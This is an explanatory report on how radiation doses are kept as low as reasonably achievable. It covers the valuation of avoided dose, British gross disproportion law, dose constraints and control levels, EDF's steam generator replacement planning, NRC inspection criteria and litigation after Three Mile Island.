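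American companies do not have to use the NRC's $5,200 for their own workers. The NRC reported in its 2026 proposal that the amount companies will spend to avoid a dose varies widely and is generally well above the agency's value. In 2022 it had called the higher values legitimate and attributed them to labor costs, especially for workers with rare skills.

This explanation complicates the case that limits don't matter. Suppose a plant sends a specialist welder home when she reaches an administrative control level of 2 rem, and replacing her costs $20,000. Each rem she avoids is then worth $10,000 to the plant, on top of any benefit to her health. If the plant chose its 2 rem level with the legal limit in mind, part of its high α is the shadow price of the limit. The NRC does not break down companies' α values, so we can't tell how much of the excess comes from keeping scarce workers under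 the limit and how much from caution about cancer.

### Gross disproportion in Britain

British law favors safety in the comparison. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to secure the roof and sides of the passages miners traveled. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach, according to CASCAIDr's summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017).

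Lord Justice Asquith explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. To justify doing nothing, the owner has to show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive has often relied on this passage, although the case was a civil claim and predates the modern safety statute.

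In the notation of Publication 37, a company following the cost-benefit rule can refuse a measure when its extra cost exceeds α times the dose it saves. Under gross disproportion, the cost has to exceed g times that amount, where g is well above 1. Asquith gave no figure for g. If g were 2, the manager could still refuse layer C, because $15,000 is more than twice $5,200, but if it were 3, she would have to buy it. Tripling α in the ordinary rule would have the same effect.

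The gross disproportion test may not last. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* recounts that the court in a later case, *Quantum v Baker*, called the test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. In 2025 the British government asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a review of nuclear regulation. The review's interim report (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025) found that companies and regulators were interpreting "reasonably practicable" in a way that fostered a culture of risk aversion. The final report recommended legislation to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk.

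The UK government has accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle. It has also issued guidance on applying ALARP, with nine principles to consider, according to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future*. In UK Parliament's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers agreed that the current system was "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious". World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* reports that they plan to finish the reforms by the end of 2027 if the legislation passes in time. If the reforms lowered g from 3 to 1, the manager could drop layer C, and her workers' doses would double from 0.05 to 0.1 rem with the dose limit unchanged.

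### Objections to the calculation

Collective dose gives a trivial dose to a huge population the same weight as a substantial dose to a few people. If a plant's discharges give a million people 0.1 millirem each, the total is 100 person-rem, and the formula would justify spending up to $520,000 to prevent it, even though each person receives only about as much radiation as they get from natural sources in four hours. ICRP acknowledges that large groups with very low doses can dominate the result. The problem is worse for long-lived waste, because ICRP's method adds up doses into the indefinite future.

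If risk is proportional to dose, though, those 100 person-rem carry an expected 0.06 deaths, however thinly the dose is spread. In practice, regulators limit which doses they add up. For reactor discharges, the NRC counts only the population within 50 miles. The objection is also weaker for workers, because planners know who they are and can usually measure their doses. But how much protection is worth buying for workers still depends on the risk at low doses. If the true risk per rem were half the NRC's figure, α would fall to $2,600 and layer B would no longer be worth buying. If there were a threshold at 1 rem of accumulated dose, and these workers stayed below it, no layer would be worth buying.

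The basic formula also doesn't depend on who receives the dose. Suppose that after A and B, one welder receives 1.05 rem and the other nineteen workers receive 0.05 rem each. The total is still 2 person-rem, so C still fails the formula's test, even if it would cut the welder's dose by 1 rem. ICRP's second term can correct for this. If the plant added a charge of $20,000 for each rem that any worker receives above 0.5 rem, C would save $5,200 for the collective dose and $11,000 for the welder's high dose, which together exceed its $15,000 price. ICRP later introduced dose constraints to address the same problem.

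Money can't fully settle questions of fairness, because the people who bear a risk may not be the ones who benefit. ICRP says that when radioactive material crosses a border, the country that releases it should value foreigners' doses at least as highly as its own citizens'. It offers only general guidance on future generations, and warns that discounting future harm, as accountants do with future costs, can change the answer substantially. Some measures also move risk from one group to another. Holding back a plant's discharges protects its neighbors but may increase the doses of the workers who handle the waste.

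The formula has an exact stopping point, but American rules do not require companies to use it for their workers or specify the value of α. This is why the NRC can complain that ALARA lacks a stopping point. When the NRC rejected petitions against ALARA in 2021, it explained that a company complies by taking reasonable measures to track and reduce doses, and does not have to reach an absolute minimum. But by 2026 the NRC had concluded that "reasonable" had gradually come to mean any available reduction, whatever its cost. A company that fears enforcement has good reason to buy layer C, because an inspector might ask why it didn't.

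A regulator could answer this complaint by fixing α. That would make decisions more predictable but also turn an uncertain estimate into a rule. The NRC usually turns to other considerations when the costs and benefits of a proposed regulation are within about a factor of five. In the example, the cost of C is within a factor of three of its benefit.

### From calculation to deliberation

In Publication 37, ICRP described optimization as basically an intuitive process that calculation can help, and did not recommend formal calculations for daily work. It also mentioned multicriteria methods, which compare options on several scales without converting everything into money. A manager using such a method might prefer one shield to another because it does better on most counts and not much worse on the rest.

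Later publications covered these other methods at greater length. ICRP's *Optimization and Decision Making in Radiological Protection* (Publication 55, 1990) began as a report on alternatives to cost-benefit analysis. The group writing it then decided that a report on all aspects of optimization, including cost-benefit analysis, would be more useful.

Publication 101, from 2006, went further and described ALARA as a frame of mind in which people keep asking whether they have done the best they can in the circumstances, according to the European ALARA Network's *Optimization of Radiation Protection* (2019). The duty is an obligation of means, which a company meets by following a sound process rather than by reaching a particular dose. Under the network's guidebook, planners find out who receives the doses and during which tasks, and check whether different assumptions would change their choice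 of measures. Cost-benefit analysis is one tool for comparing the options. Where it does not settle the choice, the people affected contribute their own value judgments.

Deliberation handles some things better than the formula does. The twenty workers may know that layer C would block an escape route, or they may care more about the welder's dose than the plant's accountant does. But deliberation still requires putting a value on dose. A committee that chooses A and B and rejects C, on grounds of cost and dose alone, has implicitly valued a person-rem at between $4,000 and $15,000. Outsiders also find it harder to check whether people deliberated well than whether they calculated correctly.

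ICRP has since set up a task group on reasonableness (the idea behind optimization) and tolerability (the idea behind dose limits). In 2021 it began a review of its whole system. The review had not produced new general recommendations when the NRC issued its proposal in 2026.

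## Dose constraints and other numbers set below the limit

Most nuclear operators plan work around a number below the legal limit. At Exelon, an American operator, workers needed a supervisor's approval to go above 2 rem in a year, although the law allowed 5. The example comes from the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Dose constraints* (2011), a study of regulators and power companies in Europe, North America and Japan.

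If numbers like this hold doses down, it matters whether people choose them through optimization or to leave a safe margin under the limit.

### One source at a time

A dose limit covers a person's total dose from regulated sources, but no single operator controls that total. Someone may live near both a reactor and a laboratory, and neither operator knows how much the other adds. ICRP therefore recommends a dose constraint for each source, so that each operator is responsible for a dose it can control.

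National regulators usually set the constraints that protect the public. For waste disposal, ICRP recommends no more than about 0.3 mSv a year, against the public limit of 1 mSv. Three sources at that level would keep a neighbor within the limit, at 0.9 mSv, but a fourth would bring the total to 1.2. ICRP accepts this possibility because it presumes one source usually contributes most of the dose. It advises a stricter constraint of about 0.1 mSv for long-lived artificial substances that may build up in the environment, if nobody can reliably predict the build-up.

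For workers, the employer normally sets the constraint, based on the doses typical of well-managed operations of the same kind. A small company without experience of such operations may need guidance from the regulator.

Planners apply a constraint before comparing costs and benefits, and discard any option they expect to exceed it. In the earlier shielding example, layer A alone left each worker with 0.25 rem, and A and B together left 0.1 rem. A constraint of 0.2 rem would rule out A alone. A manager who valued a person-rem at $5,200 would have bought both layers anyway. One who valued it at $2,600 would have bought only A, and under the constraint she would have to spend another $12,000 on B for a benefit she valued at $7,800. In Publication 37's terms, a constraint can have a shadow price even when the legal limit has none.

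A dose constraint also protects individuals whose high doses don't show in the collective total. A constraint of 0.5 rem would rule out the plan that gave one welder 1.05 rem and nineteen colleagues 0.05 rem each.

ICRPaedia's *Dose constraint* (2019) defines a constraint as a dose above which protection is unlikely to be optimized. If a dose exceeds it, ICRP therefore asks the operator to check whether protection was optimized, whether the constraint was appropriate, and whether further reductions are worthwhile. Exceeding a constraint is not in itself an offense, because planners compare it with the doses they predict, and an unexpected problem such as a seized bolt can raise the actual dose above a sound prediction. The duty to optimize continues below the constraint.

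For accidents, ICRP constrains risk instead of dose, because the dose may never occur. It multiplies the annual probability of the accident by the probability that the resulting dose would kill the person, and compares the product with a constraint of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public or 2 in 10,000 for workers. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would give a neighbor 100 mSv. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, the result is 1 in 200,000, half the public constraint. ICRP based the workers' figure on the risk from 5 mSv a year, roughly the highest average dose in some types of work where employers had already optimized protection.

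### Discharges from American sites

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numbers of this kind for reactors in 1975, fifteen years before ICRP introduced the dose constraint. The NRC's *Appendix I to Part 50* (2014) sets design objectives for each reactor's routine discharges. The estimated dose to any one neighbor should not exceed 3 millirem a year to the whole body from liquids, or 15 millirem to any organ from radioactive iodine and particles. For gases, the main objectives apply to the dose in the air near the ground, but a design can exceed them if no neighbor would receive more than 5 millirem to the whole body or 15 to the skin. The limit for the public is 100 millirem a year.

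Besides meeting these numbers, the applicant has to add every proven piece of waste treatment equipment that passes a cost-benefit test at $1,000 per person-rem, starting with the equipment that offers the best return. This closely resembles ICRP's later model, with a ceiling for the individual and optimization below it. But Appendix I also lets companies that applied for construction permits between January 1971 and June 1976 skip the cost-benefit test if their designs met another set of numbers, which the staff of the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had proposed in 1974.

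Once a reactor is running, the company must act well before its releases reach the annual objectives. If the releases in one quarter would produce a dose above half the annual objective (1.5 millirem for the whole-body dose from liquids), the company has to investigate, start correcting the problem and report to the NRC within 30 days of the end of the quarter. Releases may temporarily exceed the objectives in unusual conditions, so that the plant can keep supplying power.

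Other sites licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), such as fuel plants and laboratories, have a constraint of 10 millirem a year on the dose from their air emissions, excluding radon. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first adopted this number as a limit in 1989 under the Clean Air Act, which left two agencies regulating the same emissions. The NRC's *Constraint Level for Air Emissions of Radionuclides* (1995) proposed making the figure a constraint so that EPA could rescind its limit for these sites, which EPA (1996) then did.

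The change of name altered the consequences of exceeding 10 millirem. The site must report the dose and prevent a recurrence, and it commits a violation only if it fails to do so. Reviewers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out in 1996 that exceeding 10 millirem again would also be a violation if it happened because the company had not followed its own corrective program.

The constraint required very little change. The EPA had surveyed 367 randomly chosen sites and found a highest estimated dose of 8 millirem, with 98% of sites below 1 millirem. It then examined 43 more sites with the potential for higher emissions, and none exceeded 10 millirem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took these results as evidence that doses below 10 millirem were reasonably achievable, and did not expect emissions to change. It presented the constraint as an application of ALARA, but optimizing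 each site separately would presumably have produced a much lower number for most of them. The NRC's 2026 proposal would revise the emissions standards, and Fortune (2026) reports a critic's concern that it could allow higher doses.

### Control levels for workers

The Department of Energy (DOE) sets its administrative control level at 2 rem a year, 40% of the legal limit. *DOE 2012 Occupational Radiation Exposure* (2013) reports that 99.99% of people with a measurable dose between 2008 and 2012 stayed below that level. New facilities must meet a design criterion of 1 rem.

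Exelon required approval from more senior managers as the dose rose. A work group supervisor and the radiation protection manager could authorize up to 3 rem, a site vice-president up to 4, and an executive vice-president up to 5. Another American plant, Susquehanna, also started at 2 rem, and its managers said they would be very unlikely to let anyone exceed 4. These rules allow higher doses but require a specific manager to take responsibility for them.

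The NRC does not require companies to set such levels for workers. The Nuclear Energy Agency found that many nuclear power companies used planning values voluntarily, but that industrial, medical and research users were often less rigorous. Numbers set below the limit may therefore give the least protection to industrial radiographers, who include most of the Americans with doses above 2 rem.

British law requires an investigation, rather than an approval, when a worker's dose passes a set level. Under regulations from 1985, an employer had to investigate when a worker's dose for the year exceeded 15 mSv, three-tenths of the limit at the time. The investigation was meant to establish whether the employer was doing enough to restrict exposure, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Occupational exposure to ionising radiation 1990-1996* (1998). In 1991, after new evidence had raised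 the estimated risk of radiation, an approved code of practice also called for an investigation when a worker's dose reached 75 mSv over five years.

Few workers reached either figure. In 1996, more than 95% of the doses reported were below 5 mSv, and a single mine with high radon accounted for most of those above 15 mSv. Although the limit had fallen to 20 mSv, the 1999 regulations kept the 15 mSv level and let employers choose a lower level. They treated dose constraints separately, as a tool for planning work, not for judging the resulting doses.

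Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses pairs of numbers to assess nuclear sites. A new facility should at least meet the higher number, the basic safety level, which in some cases is the legal dose limit. The lower number is the basic safety objective. Inspectors do not normally press for further improvement below it, but the operator must still reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

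### Reference levels for patients

Patients have no dose limit, so a hospital compares its scans with those of other hospitals. A diagnostic reference level is a benchmark for one type of examination, usually expressed as something staff can measure easily, such as the scanner's radiation output.

The authority sets the reference level from a survey. Suppose twenty hospitals report their typical dose for a CT scan of the head, and the authority chooses the 75th percentile, as is usual. Fifteen hospitals are at or below the level, and the five above it have to find out why. They may have an old scanner, poor settings, or good medical reasons for the higher dose.

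ICRP recommends a local review when doses are unusually high or low for the procedure, since a very low dose can produce an image the doctor cannot use. The reference level is a check on a hospital's routine practice, so an individual patient's dose can exceed it without anyone having made a mistake.

Setting a reference level at the dose that three-quarters of surveyed hospitals stay below shows what is achievable without putting a monetary value on dose. If those hospitals get usable images with less radiation, the others probably can too, and when they do, the next survey produces a lower level. But the level only reflects current practice. If all twenty hospitals in a survey use twice as much radiation as they need, the level will be too high, and the fifteen below it will have no reason to look for reductions.

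### The numbers side by side

| Number | Who sets it | What it applies to | Share of the relevant limit | If someone exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constraint for waste disposal, 0.3 mSv a year | National regulator, on ICRP's advice | One source | 30% of 1 mSv | Review of the protection and the constraint |
| US air emissions constraint, 10 millirem a year | NRC | One site other than a power reactor | 10% of 100 millirem | Report and correction |
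| Appendix I objective for liquids, 3 millirem a year | NRC | One reactor | 3% of 100 millirem | Investigation, correction and report, starting at half the objective in one quarter |
| Appendix I figure for gases, 5 millirem a year | NRC | One reactor | 5% of 100 millirem | As for liquids |
| Administrative control level, 2 rem a year | Department of Energy | One worker | 40% of 5 rem | Approval needed in advance |
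| Exelon's guideline, 2 rem a year | The company | One worker | 40% of 5 rem | Approval needed in advance |
| Tokyo Electric's screening level, 80 mSv in five years | The company | One worker | 80% of 100 mSv | Closer control of the worker's dose |
| British investigation level (1999), 15 mSv a year | Government, or a lower level set by the employer | One worker | 75% of 20 mSv | Investigation by the employer |
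| Diagnostic reference level | National authority | A hospital's typical dose for one procedure | No limit exists | Local review |

The figure for a reactor's discharges is low, at three percent of the limit, because a neighbor may also be exposed to other sources, while the worker levels cover most or all of a person's annual dose. The shares therefore can't be used to rank the levels by strictness.

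### When a constraint becomes a second limit

Some practitioners expect inspectors and courts to treat any official number as a limit, whatever it is called. According to a conference poster published by the International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), constraints "will become limits in reality", and people will use them to judge doses after the event.

The Nuclear Energy Agency found cases where regulators were already treating constraints as limits. In Spain, industrial radiography companies agreed constraints with the regulator and wrote them into their operating manuals, and the regulator could penalize any company that exceeded them. Sweden's regulator set dose rate values for certain equipment and treated them as limits. In Japan, a government advisory committee recommended in 2011 against requiring constraints for workers. It argued that sites were already controlling doses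 well and that a uniform rule would hinder flexible management.

ICRP has acknowledged that in many languages the word "constraint" means a strict limit, but says that constraints are "not to be used or understood as prescriptive regulatory limits" and that they apply mainly to predicted doses. In a memorandum, it also conceded that it had not explained the idea clearly and that few countries had put it into practice. The Nuclear Energy Agency likewise advises that exceeding a constraint should lead to an evaluation and not count as a violation.

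This reply settles what ICRP intended, but a manager who has to explain every excess to a regulator will still plan to stay below the constraint, just as the manager with the seized bolt planned to stay below the limit. She may do so by spreading the work among more people. The Nuclear Energy Agency warns that training additional specialists can raise both individual and collective doses until they become skilled. Treating a constraint as a limit can therefore increase the total dose, which the constraint was meant to help reduce.

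### Where the lower numbers come from

The French operator EDF is the clearest example of setting workers' dose levels by optimization. Its goals allowed fewer than 420 of about 42,000 workers to exceed 10 mSv over twelve months, and fewer than 55 to exceed 14 mSv. EDF revised the goals every year, aiming for a fall of 5 to 10%, without waiting for the legal limit to change. Diagnostic reference levels cannot be derived from a dose limit, because no limit applies to patients' medical exposure.

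Tokyo Electric set its screening levels at 18 mSv a year and 80 mSv over five years to make sure that nobody exceeded the legal limits of 50 mSv and 100 mSv. The Nuclear Energy Agency concluded that several companies' levels were internal limits of this kind and probably not tools for optimization.

The American levels look closer to Tokyo Electric's than to EDF's. Sizewell B in Britain and Krško in Slovenia, where the legal limit was 20 mSv, set their levels at 10 mSv. Exelon and Susquehanna, with a limit of 50 mSv, set theirs at 20 mSv. The plants do broadly similar work, so a purely economic calculation would not obviously justify twice the dose in the United States. But four plants and companies are a small sample, and differences in labor costs or reactor design could explain some of the gap.

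Even a limit that regulators have not yet adopted can affect the choice of constraints and guidelines. The Nuclear Energy Agency advises planners to set a constraint below any new limit that is very likely within the next few years. According to Susquehanna's entry in the agency's survey, the American regulator was considering a limit of 2 rem, which was also the plant's own guideline. But the lower numbers do not always fall when the limit does. The British investigation level stayed at 15 mSv when the limit fell from 50 to 20 mSv.

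The likely effect of cutting the American limit to 2 rem depends on how companies set their own lower levels. If they chose them through optimization alone, the cut would mainly affect the roughly 130 commercial workers who exceeded 2 rem in 2024. If they instead kept requiring a first approval at 40% of the limit, that threshold would fall to 0.8 rem. More than 900 commercial workers received over 1 rem that year, so at least seven times as many people would need approval, different work or someone to replace them.

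## How workplaces carry out the duty and regulators enforce it

In 1990 the French operator EDF replaced all three steam generators at its Dampierre 1 reactor. Its planners calculated that without special precautions the job would give workers a total of 1,021 person-rem. The workers received 213. The difference came partly from several years of preparation and partly from estimates that were too high.

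### One job from start to finish

A steam generator is a heat exchanger more than 20 meters tall. Hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of narrow tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them. In many older units the tubes corroded, and crews plugged the ones that were starting to crack. Once about 15% of the tubes are plugged, the reactor can no longer produce enough electricity to be profitable, according to *Optimization of occupational radiation protection in the French PWRs Steam Generator Replacements* (2021), a training case from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

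Some of the work takes place in the chamber where reactor water enters the tubes. At Dampierre, two hours there would have given a worker about 20 mSv, and five hours 50 mSv. Dose limits therefore capped how long any one person could work in the chamber, whatever value the planners placed on avoiding a person-rem. Replacing three generators had exposed workers to a total of 2,141 person-rem at Surry 2 in Virginia in 1979, but only 290 at Ringhals 2 in Sweden ten years later, so EDF knew that large reductions were possible.

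A team from EDF, the manufacturer Framatome and the French research group CEPN divided the job into about a thousand tasks and estimated who would do each one, where, for how long and at what dose rate. The tasks affected one another. For example, taking out an old generator removed a source of radiation but also a shield against other sources. The team first found that several dozen tasks were unnecessary and deleted them.

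It then calculated the total dose as it added protective measures one by one:

| Measure added | Predicted total (person-rem) | Predicted saving (person-rem) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,021 | |
| Decontaminating the reactor's pipes | 960 | 61 |
| Keeping water in the secondary pipes | 623 | 337 |
| Using balloons to confine the decontamination | 612 | 11 |
| Removing one highly radioactive small pipe | 603 | 9 |
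| Training and motivating workers | 597 | 6 |
| Shielding | 473 | 124 |

The planners achieved the largest dose saving by rescheduling the work to keep the secondary pipes full of water, which absorbs radiation, for as long as possible. The plant's operators had to change their habits, and the IAEA credits the estimate of more than 300 person-rem with getting the decision through. The calculation was therefore useful even though the change cost nothing and there was no expense to weigh against the dose.

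For some of the other measures, EDF compared the cost with its own value for avoided dose, €1,300 per person-mSv, or €13,000 per person-rem, which is more than twice the NRC's later $5,200. Shielding was well below EDF's value, at a final cost of about €6,000 per person-rem avoided. Decontamination with the balloons was above it, at €15,000 to €36,000, and removing the small pipe saved no dose. Before the analysis was finished, EDF had already decided to try two decontamination methods because nobody in France had done the job before.

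Jobs with a high expected collective dose need approval from senior managers. *Work Management to Optimise Occupational Radiological Protection at Nuclear Power Plants* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2009) lists the thresholds that all EDF plants shared by then. A job expected to give less than 0.1 person-rem, in an area with a low dose rate, needed no special study. Above 2 person-rem, specialists had to compare several options and the plant's ALARA committee had to accept the plan. ALARA committees include departments such as maintenance, operations and radiation protection, and are usually led by a senior manager who can commit money and staff. At EDF they always include at least the plant's deputy director.

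Planners also have to count the dose workers receive from handling the protection. When EDF later replaced the generators at Bugey 2, workers received about 5 person-rem handling the shielding, but the shielding saved 51 person-rem. Better equipment can also shorten exposure. Insulation workers had the highest average dose of any group at EDF, so the company gave them screens, set work times and chose insulation that was easier to remove. Their average annual dose fell by 40% between 1998 and 2005.

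Crew size involves a similar trade-off. Besides the dose from the repair itself, every worker receives some dose while walking in, setting up, packing away and leaving. Doubling the crew therefore shortens the job by less than half and raises the total dose. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends the smallest crew that can do the work on schedule, unless individual doses, heat or other conditions require more people.

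Crews rehearse difficult tasks on full-size models, wearing the protective clothing and working in the cramped positions that the real job requires. At a French training center, workers who plug steam generator tubes cut their time in the chamber from 45 seconds to 20. The rehearsal has to be realistic, because a worker who practices without the scaffolding or the respirator may learn the wrong movements.

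Electronic dosimeters record each worker's dose as it accumulates during the job. At EDF plants, a bar code on the work permit sets the dosimeter's alarms and assigns the dose to the right task. At Dampierre, the ALARA team compared actual with predicted doses during the work, and its coordinator interviewed team leaders before they left the site. Workers could put suggestions in a box, and they could read their instructions in marked areas with less radiation.

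The final total was 213 person-rem, 260 below the plan. EDF's review attributed most of the gap to overestimated dose rates and about 60 person-rem to better behavior by the workers. But the 60 is what was left of the gap after the reviewers subtracted everything they could explain, so it may also include errors in the other estimates.

For the next replacements, EDF compared 27 combinations of cutting, welding and decontamination methods. It chose one with an estimated collective dose of 172 person-rem at a reactor with average contamination, when the lowest estimate was 171. The chosen combination included chemical decontamination, which EDF did not consider entirely reasonable on cost but accepted "for social peace". A later replacement, at Blayais 2, resulted in a collective dose of 48 person-rem, according to slides by EDF (2021). Crews there installed 100 tonnes of shielding and again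 drained the pipes as late as possible.

### Reducing radiation at the source

Workers have to put shielding up again for every outage, while removing the radioactive material lowers the dose for everyone who works nearby afterward. Much of that material is cobalt-60. Many valves contain Stellite, a hard alloy rich in ordinary cobalt. Small particles wear off, become radioactive by absorbing neutrons in the reactor core, and settle on pipes elsewhere in the plant.

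The simplest remedy is to use less cobalt. The European ALARA Network guidebook reports that EDF's designers for the new Flamanville 3 reactor started with an estimate of 44 person-rem a year, the ten-year average of the best existing plant. Using less Stellite, improving the water chemistry and changing the layout reduced the estimate to 36. A detailed study of the jobs with the highest doses then reduced it only to 35. Most of the predicted improvement came from decisions about materials and layout, which are very expensive to change once a plant is running.

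Existing plants can add a little zinc to their water. The zinc produces a thin film on metal surfaces, which slows corrosion and leaves less room for cobalt to settle. At Tsuruga 2 in Japan, dose rates around the main equipment fell by 20 to 30% after eight months of zinc injection. One isotope in natural zinc becomes radioactive in the reactor, so some plants pay for zinc with that isotope removed.

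When a reactor shuts down, operators add hydrogen peroxide to dissolve radioactive deposits, then filter them out of the water. At Braidwood in Illinois, operators first close valves to keep the dissolved material out of the steam generators. The change reduced dose rates there by 30 to 50%. It also left less water to clean, so crews could start work sooner.

### Why plants keep reducing doses

EDF set up its ALARA teams and committees before French regulators required them. One commercial reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. A 900-megawatt plant selling power at, say, $40 per megawatt-hour loses about $860,000 in sales each day it is shut down. The average American pressurized-water reactor had a collective dose of 32 person-rem in all of 2024, and avoiding all of it would be worth about $166,000 at the NRC's value per person-rem. A measure that shortens an outage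 by a day may therefore pay for itself several times over, even without counting the health benefit.

Poor outage management also raises doses. Late delivery of spare parts keeps people in radioactive areas for longer, and a badly done repair exposes a second crew. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency therefore treats good scheduling as a form of radiation protection. Lower doses and shorter outages often have the same cause, so it is difficult to credit either to the legal duty.

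Managers also compete on dose. In the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body set up after the Three Mile Island accident, asks every plant to forecast its collective dose. The industry's chief nuclear officers use the forecasts to set five-year goals, and a plant that misses its goal loses points on an index of overall performance.

International dose comparisons go down to individual jobs. Operators and regulators share records through the Information System on Occupational Exposure, which covered 354 operating reactors in 31 countries at the end of 2023, according to ISOE (2025). When Sizewell B in Britain planned to replace its reactor vessel lid for the first time, staff ranked other plants' doses for the same job. They based their dose constraint on the lowest tenth and asked those plants for advice.

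A plant that misses its dose target must at least explain why. In 2023 the Belgian reactor Doel 4 exceeded its outage target of 25 person-rem by 14%. Its operator blamed higher radiation levels and inspections that were specified only after it had set the target. Contractors can face financial penalties. At the Krško plant in Slovenia, a contractor could owe €10,000 for exceeding the planned dose by 1 person-rem, plus €5,000 for each additional 0.5 person-rem.

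Someone must also be responsible for asking for dose reductions. Health physicists, the specialists in radiation protection, typically review 200 to 300 jobs a year at an American nuclear plant. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency advises that radiation protection managers should be able to bypass other managers and take a concern to someone more senior, and at some plants their technicians can stop a job. A small radiography firm is unlikely to have a comparable department, or a reactor operator's financial reasons to fund one.

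### What American inspectors check

In the United States, the regulation 10 CFR 20.1101(b) requires companies to use procedures and engineering controls, to the extent practical, to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The NRC's *Occupational ALARA Planning and Controls* (2017) instructs inspectors to judge compliance by the company's efforts to track and reduce doses, not by individual doses.

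Under the NRC's (2019) version of the procedure, inspectors do most of this work during an outage, when they can watch crews plan and carry out jobs. They also compare planned and actual doses. The company has to investigate whether any dose above the plan was avoidable, but an overrun is not in itself a violation.

The NRC has flagged a job for attention when its actual dose exceeded 5 person-rem and was more than 50% above the plan. If poor planning or control caused the overrun, inspectors look at the plant's three-year average collective dose. A plant with a low average receives a "Green" finding, the least serious grade, which brings no additional oversight. At a plant with a high average, a job above 25 person-rem can lead to a more serious finding. These criteria come from older versions of the rules, which the NRC reissued in August 2026.

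The NRC cautioned that the three-year average was not a definition of ALARA and that a Green finding did not make the performance acceptable. But a company that mainly wants to avoid regulatory trouble could reasonably focus more on its average than on any single job.

Comparing plans with results also depends on honest and accurate plans. When workers replaced the internal structure of the core at Japan's Ikata 1 reactor in 2004, the plan allowed 180 person-rem and they received 14. The plant credited lower radiation levels than expected, along with shielding, rehearsal and remote handling. Even so, the crew could have received ten times as much without exceeding the plan. For the same job at Ikata 2, planners drew on that experience and allowed 28 person-rem, and the workers received 21. Records from similar jobs are a better check on unnecessary dose than a plant's first estimate.

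### The burden of proof in Britain

In Britain the employer has to prove that more protection was not reasonably practicable, as mine owners had to under the Coal Mines Act. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 places the same burden on employers in prosecutions.

Suppose a manager leaves out layer B from the earlier shielding example, which cost $12,000 and saved 3 person-rem. An American company could point to its dose estimates, committee minutes and tracking system as evidence of a reasonable program, and the NRC would have to find a deficiency in how the company made the decision. A British employer facing prosecution would have to justify leaving the layer out, and its records would help only if they contained a convincing reason for doing so.

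This gives British employers a stronger incentive to document the options they reject. It may also encourage them to buy protection of little value, because they would have to defend a refusal in court but are unlikely to be prosecuted for spending too much.

### The limit as a standard in court

American courts have had to decide whether ALARA also matters when someone sues for compensation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about two thousand people sued over injuries they attributed to the radiation released. To win, they had to show that the defendants breached a standard of care set by federal law.

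In 1995 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that this standard consisted of the numerical federal limits on radiation outside the plant. It rejected ALARA as too vague. Under ALARA, juries would have had to decide what was reasonable plant by plant, and an operator that had acted diligently could still have been liable.

Suppose a plant could cheaply have reduced a neighbor's annual dose from 80 millirem to 10 but did not. The NRC could take action against the plant for that failure. If the neighbor later developed cancer and sued, the ruling would prevent her from using ALARA to show a breach, because 80 millirem is below today's public limit of 100. If the plant's releases had exceeded the limit, she could show a breach but would still have to prove that the radiation caused her cancer.

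A limit can therefore determine who can sue even when it doesn't affect the choice of shielding. Halving the public limit would expose the plant in this example to a claim it can now defeat, and its lawyers might insist on the cheap reduction. The ruling binds federal courts only in the Third Circuit, and it concerned a plant's neighbors rather than its workers. But it shows that limits have a use that can't be seen from dose records alone.

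### How the duty fails

A program can produce a lot of paperwork without reducing anyone's dose. In 2013 a committee at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico reviewed five years of records. Paulus (2013), in *Five-Year ALARA Review of Dosimetry Results*, reported that doses were below the legal limits and the laboratory's own control levels, with no clear trend, and concluded that the laboratory's methods conformed with ALARA. The review did not compare the cost of further protection with the dose it would save, the comparison that separates ALARA from compliance with a limit. There may have been little dose left to save, since only six of the 2,313 people monitored in 2012 received more than 0.1 rem.

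Procedures also fail when people ignore them. In 2023, staff at Doel let a worker into a room with a high dose rate without first measuring the radiation. At Tihange, Belgium's other nuclear plant, someone left bags of radioactive waste where passing workers were exposed to radiation from them. A worker there was also given the answers to a test required for access to the site. Both plants had dose targets and radiation protection departments. Every Belgian reactor with an outage that year, except Doel 4, met its target.

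Inspectors can reach different conclusions about the same work depending on how they group it. Suppose a plant plans a repair at 10 person-rem and its workers receive 16. The overrun is 60%, so the job exceeds both of the NRC's thresholds. If the inspector instead treats the repair as four separate jobs, each planned at 2.5 person-rem and completed at 4, none reaches 5 person-rem. In 2008 guidance, the NRC told inspectors to group work reasonably, considering precedent, industry norms and special circumstances. That leaves room for judgment, so a company can't be sure in advance how an inspector will group its work.

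Managers can also lower individual doses by spreading work among more people. Suppose the hands-on part of a repair requires 10 person-rem, and each worker receives another 0.1 rem getting in and out. With five workers, the total is 10.5 person-rem and each receives 2.1 rem. With twenty, each receives 0.6 rem, but the total rises to 12 person-rem. The highest individual dose falls by more than two-thirds, while under the LNT model the expected number of resulting cancers rises by 14%. A collective dose target discourages the larger crew, but a tighter limit on individual doses could make it necessary.

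## Whether optimization is what brought doses down

Average doses at work have fallen a long way since the 1970s, and radiation authorities usually credit optimization. *Occupational radiation exposure reaches lowest value* (2012), from Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS), puts the average German dose at 3 to 4 mSv a year in the 1970s and 1980s and at 0.66 mSv in 2010, and describes the fall as "essentially due" to optimization.

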